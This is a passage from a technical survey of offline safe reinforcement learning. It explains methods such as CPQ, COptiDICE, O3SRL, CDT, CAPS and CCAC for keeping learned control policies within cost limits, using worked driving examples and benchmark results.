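With a simulator, the engineer would run the current policy for, say, 20 episodes and measure an average cost of 14. The update would then raise λ by 0.2, whatever the critic predicted. FSRL updates the multiplier from the current policy's own episodes, even for algorithms whose critics learn from old data. The new episodes are also added to the training data, where they correct the critic. An offline learner has neither correction, and a PID controller doesn't help because it only responds faster to the critic's wrong cost estimate.

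Liu and colleagues link the risky and over-cautious policies in their benchmark to errors like these. Later methods change how they estimate cost, how they use the estimate, or how much the penalty can vary.

### CPQ: ruling out actions instead of weighing them

Xu and colleagues proposed Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) as the alternative to their baselines. It has no multiplier between reward and cost. Instead, it treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and excludes every action that appears unsafe:

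1. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each recorded action, given its state, into a short code and to reconstruct it. Training keeps the codes of recorded actions close to a standard normal distribution.
2. In each recorded state, the method samples several actions from the current policy. It flags an action as unfamiliar if its code is further than a threshold d from the standard normal distribution.
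3. As in FASP, training pushes up the predicted cost of flagged actions. The weight on this push stops growing once their predicted cost exceeds 1.5 times the limit, or 15 for a limit of 10.
4. The reward critic learns from the target r + γ · I · Q_r(s′, a′), where I is 1 if the predicted cost of the next action is within the limit and 0 otherwise.
5. The policy maximises I · Q_r(s, a), so it gains nothing from an action with a predicted cost over the limit.

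Suppose a step earns a reward of 1, the next action has a predicted future reward of 50, and γ is 0.99. The target is 50.5 if the next action passes the cost check and 1 if it fails. The reward critic therefore learns lower values for actions that lead to states where the policy would then act unsafely. CPQ would exclude action A from the comparison of constraints and switches because its predicted cost is 12. It would also exclude B if the autoencoder flagged it as unfamiliar, leaving C.

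Xu and colleagues first tried combining the raised costs with an ordinary multiplier, but this did not work well. Raising the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions also raises it for recorded actions near the edge of the data. The multiplier depends on the size of these distorted predictions, while CPQ is affected only if the distortion puts a prediction on the wrong side of the limit.

The CPQ experiments used three simulated walking and running robots, with joint torque as the cost, a proxy for motor wear. Half of the two million recorded steps came from a safe policy trained with a cost limit of 30, and half from an unsafe policy with higher reward. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while staying within the limit. The method of Le and colleagues, adapted to continuous actions, diverged on all three robots.

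CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to false alarms from the autoencoder. The threshold d therefore matters a lot. The design also assumes that rewards are never negative. If every step had a reward of −1, a future value of zero would be the best possible, and the reward critic would assign higher values to the actions it is meant to exclude. Like the simple switch described earlier, CPQ ignores cost already incurred, because it compares future cost with the full limit in every state.

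### COptiDICE: optimising where the policy spends its time

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) avoids training a policy and its critics against each other by optimising d(s, a), the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. Average cost per step is then a weighted sum of the recorded costs. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a limit of 10 on total discounted cost becomes (1 − γ) · 10 = 0.1 per step.

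Suppose the recorded drivers spent 80% of their time on open road, at a cost of 0.02 per step, and 20% at junctions, at a cost of 0.3 per step. Their average cost is 0.076, within the limit of 0.1. A new policy takes a faster route and spends 40% of its time at junctions. The method gives each recorded junction step a weight of 2 and each open-road step a weight of 0.75, so the average cost becomes 0.132. The new policy exceeds the limit even if it handles each junction as the recorded drivers did.

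These multipliers are the corrections w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_D(s, a), where d_D is the distribution in the log. The optimisation maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the log, subject to the cost limit and a flow condition, which requires the time spent in each state to match how often episodes start there or arrive from other states. Without the flow condition, the method could count the reward the car gets for arriving but leave out the cost it incurs on the way.

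For any multiplier λ, the best correction has a closed form:

w(s, a) = max(0, g(e / α)), with e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

ν acts as a value function and enforces the flow condition, α sets how closely the method stays to the log, and g is an increasing function that depends on the measure of distance. Steps that turn out better than expected after subtracting the cost penalty get a larger weight. The method updates λ as before, using the reweighted average cost as the estimate. Finally, a policy network learns to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

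The reweighted average is still an estimate from limited data, so Lee and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. They imagine an adversary who changes how much each recorded sample counts to make the policy's cost look as high as possible. The adversary's version of the data must still satisfy the flow condition, and it may differ from the real data by at most ε in KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ).

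Ignore the flow condition and suppose that 8% of equally weighted samples have a cost of 1 and the rest have none. The plain estimate is 0.08. With ε at 0.01, the adversary can raise the share of costly samples to about 12%, so the bound is about 0.12 and λ rises instead of falling. A larger ε gives a more cautious policy. However, the adversary can only reweight what is in the log, so if no recorded drive includes a crash, the upper bound on crashes is zero for any ε.

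Lee and colleagues compared methods on 10,000 small random problems with a limit of 0.1 per step. When the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.11, the full method generally met the limit, while the baselines and the version without the upper bound far exceeded it. With very little data, the bound also reduced reward. On larger simulated robot tasks, the full method met the limit more reliably than the version without the bound, which often exceeded it. On DSRL, however, the full method's average cost was over twice the limit in each of the three simulator families.

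### Repairing the cost estimate in newer DICE methods

COptiDICE belongs to a family of methods called DICE, for distribution correction estimation. Newer reward-only members of the family perform better on large tasks by using a semi-gradient, which treats the value of the next state as fixed when updating the value of the current one. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a cost limit to one of these newer methods fails completely, because the cost estimate no longer measures the new policy's cost.

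With semi-gradients, ν no longer enforces the flow condition. Kim and colleagues prove that w then becomes a ratio of action probabilities, π(a|s) / π_D(a|s), where π_D is the behaviour policy. This ratio reflects how the new policy acts in each state but not how often it reaches that state. In the driving example, the cost estimate would still be based on the car spending 20% of its time at junctions, so it would stay at 0.076 while the true cost was 0.132, and the multiplier would fall.

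The same change explains part of the better performance. The original method can give zero weight to every recorded action in some states, which leaves the policy with nothing to imitate there. A ratio of action probabilities must average 1 in each state, so at least one action always has a positive weight.

Their method, CORSDICE, keeps the semi-gradient training and adds a second optimisation that recovers the missing ratio of state visits, w(s), by imposing the flow condition again. Multiplying it by the action ratio gives a valid estimate of cost:

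Ĉ = average over the log of w(s) · w(a|s) · c(s, a)

This second optimisation applies a nonlinear function to an average, and using a single sample in place of the average would bias the result. CORSDICE therefore first trains an extra network to predict the average. Kim and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on DSRL. The formula corrects the error that semi-gradients introduce, but it still depends on data coverage. CORSDICE also sets its multiplier using the cost estimate itself, whereas COptiDICE uses an upper bound.

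### O3SRL: choosing among a few penalty weights

An unrestricted multiplier can drift to any value. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents O3SRL, which instead chooses the multiplier from a short list, with five weights between 0 and 5 in the main experiments. "Online optimization" refers to updating this choice each round, and the method doesn't interact with the environment.

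In each round, O3SRL draws a weight λ and gives every recorded step a new reward:

r′ = r − λ · (c − (1 − γ)κ)

With λ at 5, γ at 0.99 and a limit of 5, a step with a cost of 1 loses 4.75 and a step without cost gains 0.25. An ordinary offline algorithm, TD3+BC, makes ten updates to the policy with these rewards. EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among uncertain options, then updates the probability P of the weight it used:

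P(λ) ← P(λ) · exp(−ηV / P(λ))

V is the policy's estimated value under the new rewards, and the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The minus sign makes EXP3 favour weights under which the policy scores badly. When estimated cost is above the limit, the policy scores worse under larger weights, so EXP3 shifts towards a larger penalty, as the ordinary multiplier does.

This needs much less computing than the method of Le and colleagues, which runs four off-policy evaluations per round. Chemingui and colleagues present it as avoiding such evaluation, but V comes from the learner's own critic. If that critic underestimates cost, V is too high for the large weights, and EXP3 chooses them less often. The cap of 5 keeps an overestimate from increasing the penalty forever.

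O3SRL was the only one of nine methods compared whose average cost stayed within a strict limit of 5 on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. CAPS and FISOR, the next best, each met the limit on six. On the running task with a drone, O3SRL's normalised cost, where 1 is the limit, averaged 0.68 over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.18. These figures imply that one run's cost was about twice the limit and the other two had almost none. O3SRL also met a limit of 10 on six of seven SafetyGymnasium tasks.

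Chemingui and colleagues also trained policies with each weight fixed, on a task where a drone flies in circles. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost:

| Penalty weight | Limit 5 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, lowest | 0.90, 18.18 | 0.90, 4.54 | 0.90, 2.27 |
| Fixed, second | 0.86, 16.52 | 0.87, 4.33 | 0.87, 2.21 |
| Fixed, third | 0.55, 2.47 | 0.75, 2.80 | 0.82, 1.88 |
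| Fixed, fourth | 0.47, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.04 | 0.52, 0.08 |
| Fixed, highest | 0.39, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.42, 0.00 |
| O3SRL | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.36 | 0.65, 0.85 |

At a limit of 5, the fourth fixed weight does nearly as well as O3SRL, but finding that weight requires running the policies. At a limit of 40, every fixed weight produces a policy that either exceeds the limit or uses less than a tenth of it. By switching between weights during training, O3SRL reaches a useful compromise that no fixed weight achieves.

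The results still depend on the settings. Cost on the drone's circling task rose to 13.32 times the limit with a cap of 2 instead of 5, and to 4.87 times the limit with 100 policy updates per round instead of ten. When the weights were spaced evenly, rather than more closely at the low end, cost on the drone's running task was 1.95 times the limit. Chemingui and colleagues compared settings by running the policies in the simulator, as was done for MOReL and QPT. Their convergence proof applies to an average over the policies from all rounds, but their experiments use the policy from the last round.

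### LexiSafe: safety first, then reward

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same constrained problem by ranking the objectives instead of trading them off from the start. Training first reduces cost, then raises reward among policies within the limit. The name comes from lexicographic order, in which a second criterion matters only once the first is satisfied.

LexiSafe uses expectiles to train its critics on recorded actions only. Its policy imitates those actions with different weights in each phase:

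safety phase: weight = exp(−β_c · A_c)

reward phase: weight = exp(β_r · A_r − λ · A_c)

A_c is an action's predicted cost minus the value of its state, A_r is the same difference for reward, and β_c and β_r set how selective the policy is. With β_c at 1, an action whose predicted cost is 2 below the state's value gets a weight of 7.4, and one whose predicted cost is 2 above it gets 0.14.

Both phases train the same network, so the reward phase could undo what the safety phase achieved. The λ term is meant to prevent this. Yang and colleagues describe the cost used to update λ as an estimate for the current policy, but suggest computing it from a random batch of the log. The recorded costs measure the behaviour policy, so λ can be wrong for the new one. If the recorded costs average 25 and the limit is 10, λ keeps rising even when the new policy's cost is 2. If they average 4, λ stays at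 zero even when the new policy's cost is 14.

The measured results are good despite this, possibly because the policy only imitates recorded actions and the published algorithm repeats the safety phase at every training step. On 12 DSRL tasks, with five training runs each, LexiSafe's average cost was between 0.18 and 0.92 of the limit. Yang and colleagues say they follow the DSRL protocol and report costs only relative to the limit. LexiSafe's average reward was 0.79 on five speed-limit tasks and 0.61 on seven BulletSafetyGym tasks. LSPC-O, a version of LSPC, also met the limit on all 12 tasks, with average rewards of 0.77 and 0.54. LexiSafe earned more reward but had higher costs, averaging 0.65 and 0.50 of the limit, compared with 0.15 and 0.23 for LSPC-O.

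A second version of LexiSafe handles several costs in order of priority. In a MetaDrive task with easy roads and dense traffic, Yang and colleagues ranked crashes above speeding, then reversed the order. In both cases, training brought the higher-ranked cost under its limit, then the other, and then raised reward while keeping both within their limits. They also tried subtracting a fixed weighted sum of the two costs from the reward, but no crash weight they tested, from 10 to 5,000, made this as safe as LexiSafe. The comparison supports ranking over fixed weights in one driving environment, but it leaves out the more similar alternative, a Lagrangian method with a separate adaptive multiplier for each cost.

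## Training by imitation or by conditioning on a cost limit

Methods with an adaptive penalty need an estimate of the new policy's cost throughout training. Imitation doesn't, because it trains a network to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. It needs no critic to evaluate actions that are missing from the log, but the engineer still has to decide which recordings to imitate.

### Copying only the episodes within the limit

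Researchers call this kind of imitation "behaviour cloning" (BC). OSRL's BC-All baseline imitates every episode in the log, while its BC-Safe baseline imitates only the episodes within the cost limit.

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, compared both on the 38 DSRL tasks, at three limits per task. The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost. It includes their own method, TraC, and the sequence model CDT, both described below:

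| Simulator | BC-All | BC-Safe | TraC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.54, 1.06 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.68, 1.04 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42, 2.06 | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.53, 0.55 | 0.42, 0.80 |

BC-Safe's average cost is within the limit in all three simulators, while BC-All's is at least twice the limit. But BC-Safe's reward is between a fifth and more than half lower than BC-All's.

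The ten drives from the cost-reward plot show why BC-Safe loses that reward. With a limit of 10, BC-Safe copies drives A to D and discards the other six. A perfect copy of these four has an average cost of 3.5 and an average reward of about 23, well below drive D's 38, because BC-Safe copies the timid drives as closely as the good one. The filter is also stricter than a limit on average cost requires. A perfect copy of drives A to G would have an average cost of 8.7 and an average reward of 40, even though three of those seven drives exceed the limit. Discarding a drive for one bad manoeuvre also discards the good driving before and after the manoeuvre.

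BC-Safe does worse when few episodes are safe. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments with cost limits of 5 and 10, which only 4.9% to 28.6% of the recorded episodes met. BC-Safe's average cost exceeded the limit on five of nine tasks, by a factor of up to 3.5, even though every episode it copied was safe. An imitator's small errors can take the car somewhere none of the safe drivers went, and the filtered log has no example of how to recover from there.

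BC-Safe, which copies only safe episodes, is still the baseline to run first, because it has no critic or multiplier to tune. If a more elaborate method does no better, its extra parts haven't helped. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues with a cost limit of 10, BC-Safe exceeded the limit on only one of the 38 tasks.

### Learning from bad episodes too

TraC, short for trajectory classification, also uses the episodes that BC-Safe throws away, as examples of what to avoid:

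1. Train a reference policy by copying the whole log.
2. Label the safe episodes with the highest rewards as desirable. Label the safe episodes with the lowest rewards, and all unsafe episodes, as undesirable.
3. Weight the desirable episodes between 0.5 and 1, with more weight for more reward. Every unsafe episode has a weight of 1, however much reward it earned.
4. Train the new policy so that a classifier built from it tells the two groups apart.

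The classifier isn't a separate network. It scores an episode by how much likelier the new policy is than the reference to take the recorded actions:

score = Σ γᵗ · α · log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

where α is a scaling factor. A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability that the episode is desirable. If the two policies are identical, the score is 0 and the probability is 50%. If the new policy is 10% likelier to take each of ten recorded actions, the score is 0.95 (with α at 1 and no discounting) and the probability is 72%. Training raises this probability for desirable episodes and lowers it for undesirable ones.

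The sigmoid levels off, so once the classifier is confident, further lowering the probabilities of actions in bad episodes barely improves the objective. A simpler objective would directly reduce the log-probability of every action in a bad episode, but a logarithm has no lower bound, so training could keep improving that objective forever by pushing a few probabilities towards zero.

TraC earned more reward than BC-Safe in all three simulators and met the cost limit on every BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive task. In tests on three tasks, training on only the undesirable episodes gave very low rewards and sometimes high costs, because a policy can avoid bad driving in many ways without driving well. Training on only the desirable episodes worked fairly well, and using both worked best. When the reference policy was not pretrained, average reward in BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and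 cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

Because TraC labels whole episodes, it discourages the good manoeuvres in an unsafe drive along with the bad ones, unless the good ones also appear in desirable drives. The labels also depend on the cost limit, so changing the limit requires retraining.

### Asking for a reward and a cost

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces CDT, a method that keeps all the episodes and gives the network the outcome of each one. CDT uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Each step of an episode has four items, or tokens: the reward still to come, the cost still to come (the cost-to-go), the state and the action.

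For a recorded episode, the two totals are known at every step because the rest of the episode is in the log. If a drive incurred 25 units of cost, its first cost-to-go token is 25 and its last is whatever the final step cost. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the recent tokens:

loss = −log π(a | recent tokens) − w · entropy

The entropy term, with weight w, keeps the policy's actions somewhat random. The method is still imitation, but the network can learn that drivers with a remaining cost of 25 behaved differently from those with a remaining cost of 2.

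When the policy is in use, nobody knows the future totals, so the user supplies them. The first cost-to-go is the cost limit and the first reward token is a desired reward. After each step, the system subtracts what the car has actually received. Here is a short invented episode with a limit of 10 and a desired reward of 50:

| Step | Reward token | Cost-to-go | What the car does | Reward | Cost |
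|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | Overtakes cleanly | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 42 | 10 | Cuts a corner | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 33 | 6 | Speeds on a straight | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 1 | Slows down | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | Clips a parked car | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 18 | −2 | ? | | |

The falling cost-to-go makes the policy more cautious in step 4, because the recorded drivers with 1 unit of cost left to incur mostly drove carefully. But it doesn't prevent the collision. By step 6 the cost-to-go is negative, which never happens in a recording, so the network has no training examples for that case.

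The user can also request an impossible combination of reward and cost. In the ten-drive log, for example, no drive has a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. Given that request, the network might produce a reward of 80 and a cost of 30, or a reward of 38 and a cost of 10, and nothing in ordinary training favours the safer response. CDT addresses this by adding artificial examples. It picks a cost and a reward higher than any recorded at that cost, then finds the highest-reward episode that stays within the cost. For a request of 80 and 10, this is drive D, with a reward of 38 and a cost of 8. CDT copies drive D, adds 42 to all its reward tokens and 2 to all its cost-to-go tokens, and puts the copy in the training set. This teaches the network to stay within the requested cost when it can't also reach the requested reward.

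A drive may have combined a high reward with a low cost by luck, and this procedure would copy it many times. To limit this risk, Liu and colleagues filter out isolated outliers and use several episodes near the best one.

They tested CDT on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a limit of 10:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Transformer with a cost token only | 0.86 | 4.42 |
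| CDT without the artificial examples | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| CDT with no randomness in its actions | 0.86 | 4.55 |
| CDT | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Only BC-Safe and the full CDT, with or without the entropy term, kept average costs within the limit. Adding a cost token alone did not, and CDT without the artificial examples exceeded the limit on all five tasks. In a further test that held the requested cost fixed and raised the requested reward, CDT without the artificial examples eventually exceeded the limit, while the full CDT stayed within it.

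CDT did less well in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. It met a cost limit of 10 on all five tasks where robots run under a speed limit, but exceeded it on 14 of the 16 SafetyGymnasium navigation and circling tasks.

### Why asking for a cost does not ensure it

One reason is that a low cost can result from luck. At the blind junction, one fast pass in fifty ends in a collision. Suppose that half the recorded drivers slow down, which always prevents a collision. If the user requests a cost of zero, the network imitates the drivers who had no collision, who include 98 fast drivers for every 100 slow ones. The policy therefore drives fast 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% in the log, and the collision rate barely changes from 1%. If the user also requests a reward that only fast drivers earned, the policy always drives fast, and the collision rate doubles to 2%.

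Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule for a perfectly trained network:

chance of action = its share in the log × P(requested totals | action) / P(requested totals)

The rule favours actions that often preceded the requested totals, whether they caused them or not.

They also show that the gap between requested and actual totals is at most of the order of

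ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where H is the number of steps, α is the smallest chance, from any starting state, that the behaviour policy produces exactly the requested totals, and ε reflects randomness. In a similar theorem by Hu and colleagues, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. Ignoring constant factors, with H at 100 and ε at 0.0001, the bound is 4 if half the episodes match the request and 102 if only 1% do. So a rare request can fail badly even in a nearly predictable environment.

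*SaFormer* (2023), an early transformer with a cost request, reports a possible example of this. On a simulated running robot, it met 11 of 12 limits without retraining. It missed only the strictest limit on the smallest dataset, which had 202 episodes, while each of the others had over 1,000.

Another problem is that the loss rewards matching the log, so it penalizes ending 5 units above the requested cost no more than ending 5 units below. Where the log contains mostly unsafe episodes, the policy will tend towards unsafe actions when its predictions are uncertain.

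### Treating the limit as a boundary

CDT treats a cost limit of 10 as a target cost of 10. Few logged episodes cost almost exactly that much, and those that do are close to violating the limit. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that reward is a target while cost is a boundary, so the reward and cost tokens should work differently.

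Their method, B2R, first discards every episode over the limit, as BC-Safe does. It then shifts the cost-to-go of each remaining episode by a constant:

new cost-to-go = old cost-to-go + (κ − total cost of the episode)

With a limit of 10, B2R adds 6 to the cost-to-go of drive C, which cost 4, so it falls from 10 to 6 instead of from 4 to 0. Drives A, B and D also start at 10. The transformer learns that a starting cost-to-go of 10 can belong to any safe drive, and it uses the reward token to determine which of those drives to imitate. In effect, B2R is BC-Safe with a memory of recent steps, a requested reward and a running count of the cost still allowed.

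In a simplified driving task with a speed limit of 10, a policy trained only on drives at exactly that speed kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. B2R also learned from slower drives and held a steady speed below the limit. Su and colleagues report that B2R met the cost limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks. In SafetyGymnasium, its average reward was 0.42 and its average cost was 0.73, which is a higher reward than BC-Safe's at about the same cost.

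They also give a lower bound on the probability that an episode stays within the limit, assuming that the policy's implicit cost predictions are accurate and that the planned total is below the limit by some margin. The bound is weak even under these assumptions. For an episode of 200 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, a limit of 10, a planned cost of 5 and nearly perfect predictions, it is only 22%.

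Unlike CDT, B2R learns nothing from unsafe episodes, and it must be retrained whenever the cost limit changes because the limit determines both the filter and the shift.

### Adding penalties and critics to the transformer

RCDT, Bai and colleagues' method, keeps the adjustable request and adds a cost penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, to the imitation loss. It gives more weight to episodes with a good combination of reward and cost, and uses predicted reward to steer the policy towards better actions. These additions address the problem of imitating unsafe data, and Bai and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods on DSRL. But the multiplier makes training depend on a cost estimate again, which imitation had avoided.

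QPT, whose cost critic featured earlier, makes fuller use of critics. During training, it minimises

imitation error − α₁ · predicted reward + α₂ · predicted cost

QPT divides each weight α by the average size of the critic's predictions, so the same setting has a similar effect on tasks with different scales. The critics let QPT combine parts of different episodes. For example, if one recorded drive was good before a junction and another was good after it, the critics can favour both parts, although no single recorded drive contains both.

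QPT also uses its critics to choose actions. It gives the transformer several pairs of requested reward and cost at once, so the user doesn't have to guess a suitable reward. Each pair produces a candidate action. QPT drops the candidates whose predicted cost exceeds their cost-to-go, then takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. Hu and colleagues note that using more candidates widens the search but also makes QPT more exposed to errors in the critics.

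Their full ablation covers the driving task (*harddense*) and the hopping robot (*HopperVelocity*) from the earlier discussion of QPT's cost critic. "Examples" are artificial ones like CDT's, and "selection" is the choice among candidates. The table gives reward, then cost:

| Parts added to the transformer | *harddense* | *HopperVelocity* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.04, 1.49 |
| Examples | 0.40, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.65 |
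| Examples, reward critic | 0.48, 0.94 | 0.85, 0.99 |
| Examples, cost critic | 0.43, 0.14 | 0.15, 0.22 |
| Examples, both critics | 0.49, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Examples, selection | 0.46, 0.91 | 0.56, 0.60 |
| Both critics, selection | 0.50, 0.93 | 0.66, 0.56 |
| All | 0.50, 0.81 | 0.88, 0.45 |

On *HopperVelocity*, the artificial examples, an idea from CDT, give the largest single improvement. Training with only the reward critic then raises reward to 0.85 but brings cost almost to the limit, and adding the cost critic lowers both. Selection raises reward only from 0.54 to 0.56 in the version trained without critics, but from 0.69 to 0.88 in the version trained with them, where it also slightly lowers cost. This is probably because better training produces better candidates to choose from.

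On *harddense*, all the parts together raised reward only from 0.37 to 0.50, and the plain transformer's result had a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. Hu and colleagues chose these two tasks partly because QPT had produced large improvements on them, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

In the main comparison, QPT's average reward was slightly higher than BC-Safe's in SafetyGymnasium (0.42 against 0.36) and BulletSafetyGym (0.62 against 0.58), and much higher in MetaDrive (0.71 against 0.36). On two tasks where a simulated car has to press buttons, QPT's normalised reward was −0.15 and −0.33, which means it earned less than the lowest-reward episode in the dataset.

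### Changing the limit after training

BC-Safe, TraC and B2R need a separate policy for each cost limit, so a delivery company that wants a stricter limit near schools than on quiet roads would have to train two. CDT, RCDT and QPT take the limit as an input, so the company could use one policy for both, although each limit should be within the range of the data.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get the same flexibility without a cost request. Their method, CAPS, trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, and optionally some that balance the two. None of them depends on the limit. At every step:

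1. Each policy proposes an action.
2. CAPS adds the cost so far to the predicted future cost of each action and discards those that exceed the limit.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the car has already incurred a cost of 6. The fast policy's action has a predicted future cost of 5, and the careful policy's has 2. CAPS chooses the careful action because the fast one would bring the predicted total to 11, which is over the limit. With a limit of 12, it would choose the fast action, using the same networks.

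The predicted cost assumes that the car takes the proposed action once and then follows the careful policy. CAPS therefore allows a fast action if the careful policy could still finish the episode within the limit. This resembles the switches with a fallback policy described earlier, but here the fallback also learns from the log.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that, with a perfect cost critic, the expected total cost is at most κ + Tε whenever the cost limit κ is achievable. T is the number of steps, and ε is the most that chance in a single step can change the lowest achievable future cost. In a deterministic environment, ε is 0, so the limit holds. With 200 steps, an ε of 0.05 and a limit of 10, the bound is 20.

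They tested two versions, built on different offline algorithms, and compared them with CDT. The table gives the number of the 38 tasks that each method kept within the limit. The higher limit in each pair applies to SafetyGymnasium:

| Limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

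CAPS is safer than CDT throughout, but although it accepts any cost limit, it cannot always meet it. At the strictest setting, both versions of CAPS fail on more than half the tasks. An engineer who plans to tighten the limit later should test the policy at the tightest value.

CAPS did nearly as well with two policies as with four, and eight added little. The policies share most of their network, and this sharing generally improved results but can weaken the fallback. On one navigation task, it raised the careful policy's reward from about −0.1 to 0.33 and its cost from near 0 to around 20. When Chemingui and colleagues trained separate critics to evaluate each policy's cost, the critics predicted violations so often that CAPS kept falling back on the action with the lowest predicted cost, and rewards dropped. The accuracy of the cost critic again limits the method.

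CCAC (constraint-conditioned actor-critic) gives the policy and both critics the remaining allowance as an input. During training, each recorded episode's allowance starts at that episode's total cost and falls as in CDT. As in FASP, a generator and a classifier supply suspect state-action pairs, but in CCAC they do so for different allowances. Training raises the predicted cost of these pairs. The multiplier also depends on the allowance, so the penalty can be stronger when less remains.

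CCAC met the limit on all nine tasks where BC-Safe had so few safe episodes, with an average cost of 0.39. Its average reward was 0.91, where 1 is the reward of the best recorded episode within the limit. CDT had a reward of 0.90 and a cost of 1.84. In a harder test, the allowance increased halfway through an episode, which never happens in the training data, and CCAC used the increase without breaking the limit. In another harder test, the researchers removed all the episodes below a certain cost and set the limit to half that cost, so BC-Safe would have had nothing to copy. CCAC still averaged a reward of 0.85 and a cost of 0.25, compared with a cost of 2.41 for CDT. It presumably did this by combining safe stretches of unsafe episodes.

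These are the strongest results here for learning from mostly unsafe data, but they come from simulated robots with compact states. The researchers warn that the generator and classifier could become a bottleneck when states and actions have more dimensions. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) also conditions on the limit, and adds a model that converts the critic's discounted cost into the undiscounted total that the limit applies to.

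Each added limit multiplies the possible combinations, and Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, found that CDT severely violated limits when their combination was missing from its training data. CORMA trains one network per limit to predict which reward is realistic given the remaining allowance, then combines the predictions with weights that depend on the situation. The weights are crucial because equal weights can aim too high. If the fuel limit allows a reward of about 60 and the wear limit only about 40, giving equal weight to two equally confident predictions produces a reward of 50, which is too high for the wear limit.

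### What each method needs

| Method | Extra models | To change the limit | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | None | Retrain | Many episodes meet the limit |
| TraC | Reference policy | Retrain | The log has clear good and bad examples |
| B2R | None | Retrain | Safe episodes vary in reward |
| CDT | None | Change the input | Outcomes depend little on luck and the request is common in the log |
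| RCDT | Predictors of reward and cost | Change the input | The cost estimate is sound |
| QPT | Reward and cost critics | Change the input | The critics rank actions well |
| CAPS | Reward and cost critics | Change the filter | The cost critic is accurate and the careful policy is safe |
| CCAC | Critics, generator, classifier | Change the input | The generator produces realistic states |

Transformers also need more computation, which grows with the square of the sequence length, and every added limit lengthens the sequence. CORMA replaces the transformer with Mamba, a type of network whose computation grows in proportion to the length, and Ni and colleagues report 37% less delay per decision than with transformer methods. CAPS needs two full training runs of an ordinary offline algorithm, plus a step for each policy that takes less computation, and trains much faster than CDT.

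If the limit is fixed and the log has plenty of safe episodes, there is little reason to use a method other than BC-Safe, TraC or B2R unless it has a measured gain in reward. If the limit will change, CAPS with two policies is a sensible starting point, because an engineer can inspect the predicted costs behind each choice. If very few episodes meet the limit, imitation has too little safe behavior to copy, so a method with critics, such as CCAC, is the better candidate.

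## Training for safety in every state

A limit on average cost is too loose for collisions, and an engineer may want a policy that avoids every violation it can. Such a policy has to stay in feasible states, from which it can still avoid all future violations. Reachability analysis, a technique from control theory, identifies these states by working out what a system can still reach or avoid from each state. Several offline methods estimate which states are feasible from logged data.

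### Valuing a state by the worst violation ahead

Let h(s) be a score that is positive when state s breaks the safety rule and zero or negative when it doesn't. If the rule is to stay at least 5 metres behind other vehicles, h could be 5 minus the current gap in metres. A car 40 metres behind a stopped truck then has h = −35, whatever its speed.

Its hazard value, V_h, does depend on speed. This is the largest h from now on, under the policy that keeps that maximum as low as possible:

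V_h(s) = min over policies of max(h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …)

If hard braking can stop the car 12 metres short of the truck, the worst h ahead is 5 − 12 = −7, so the state is feasible. If the car is going so fast that even hard braking ends in contact, the worst h is at least 5, so the state is infeasible even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed, so it shows which actions keep the car in the feasible region.

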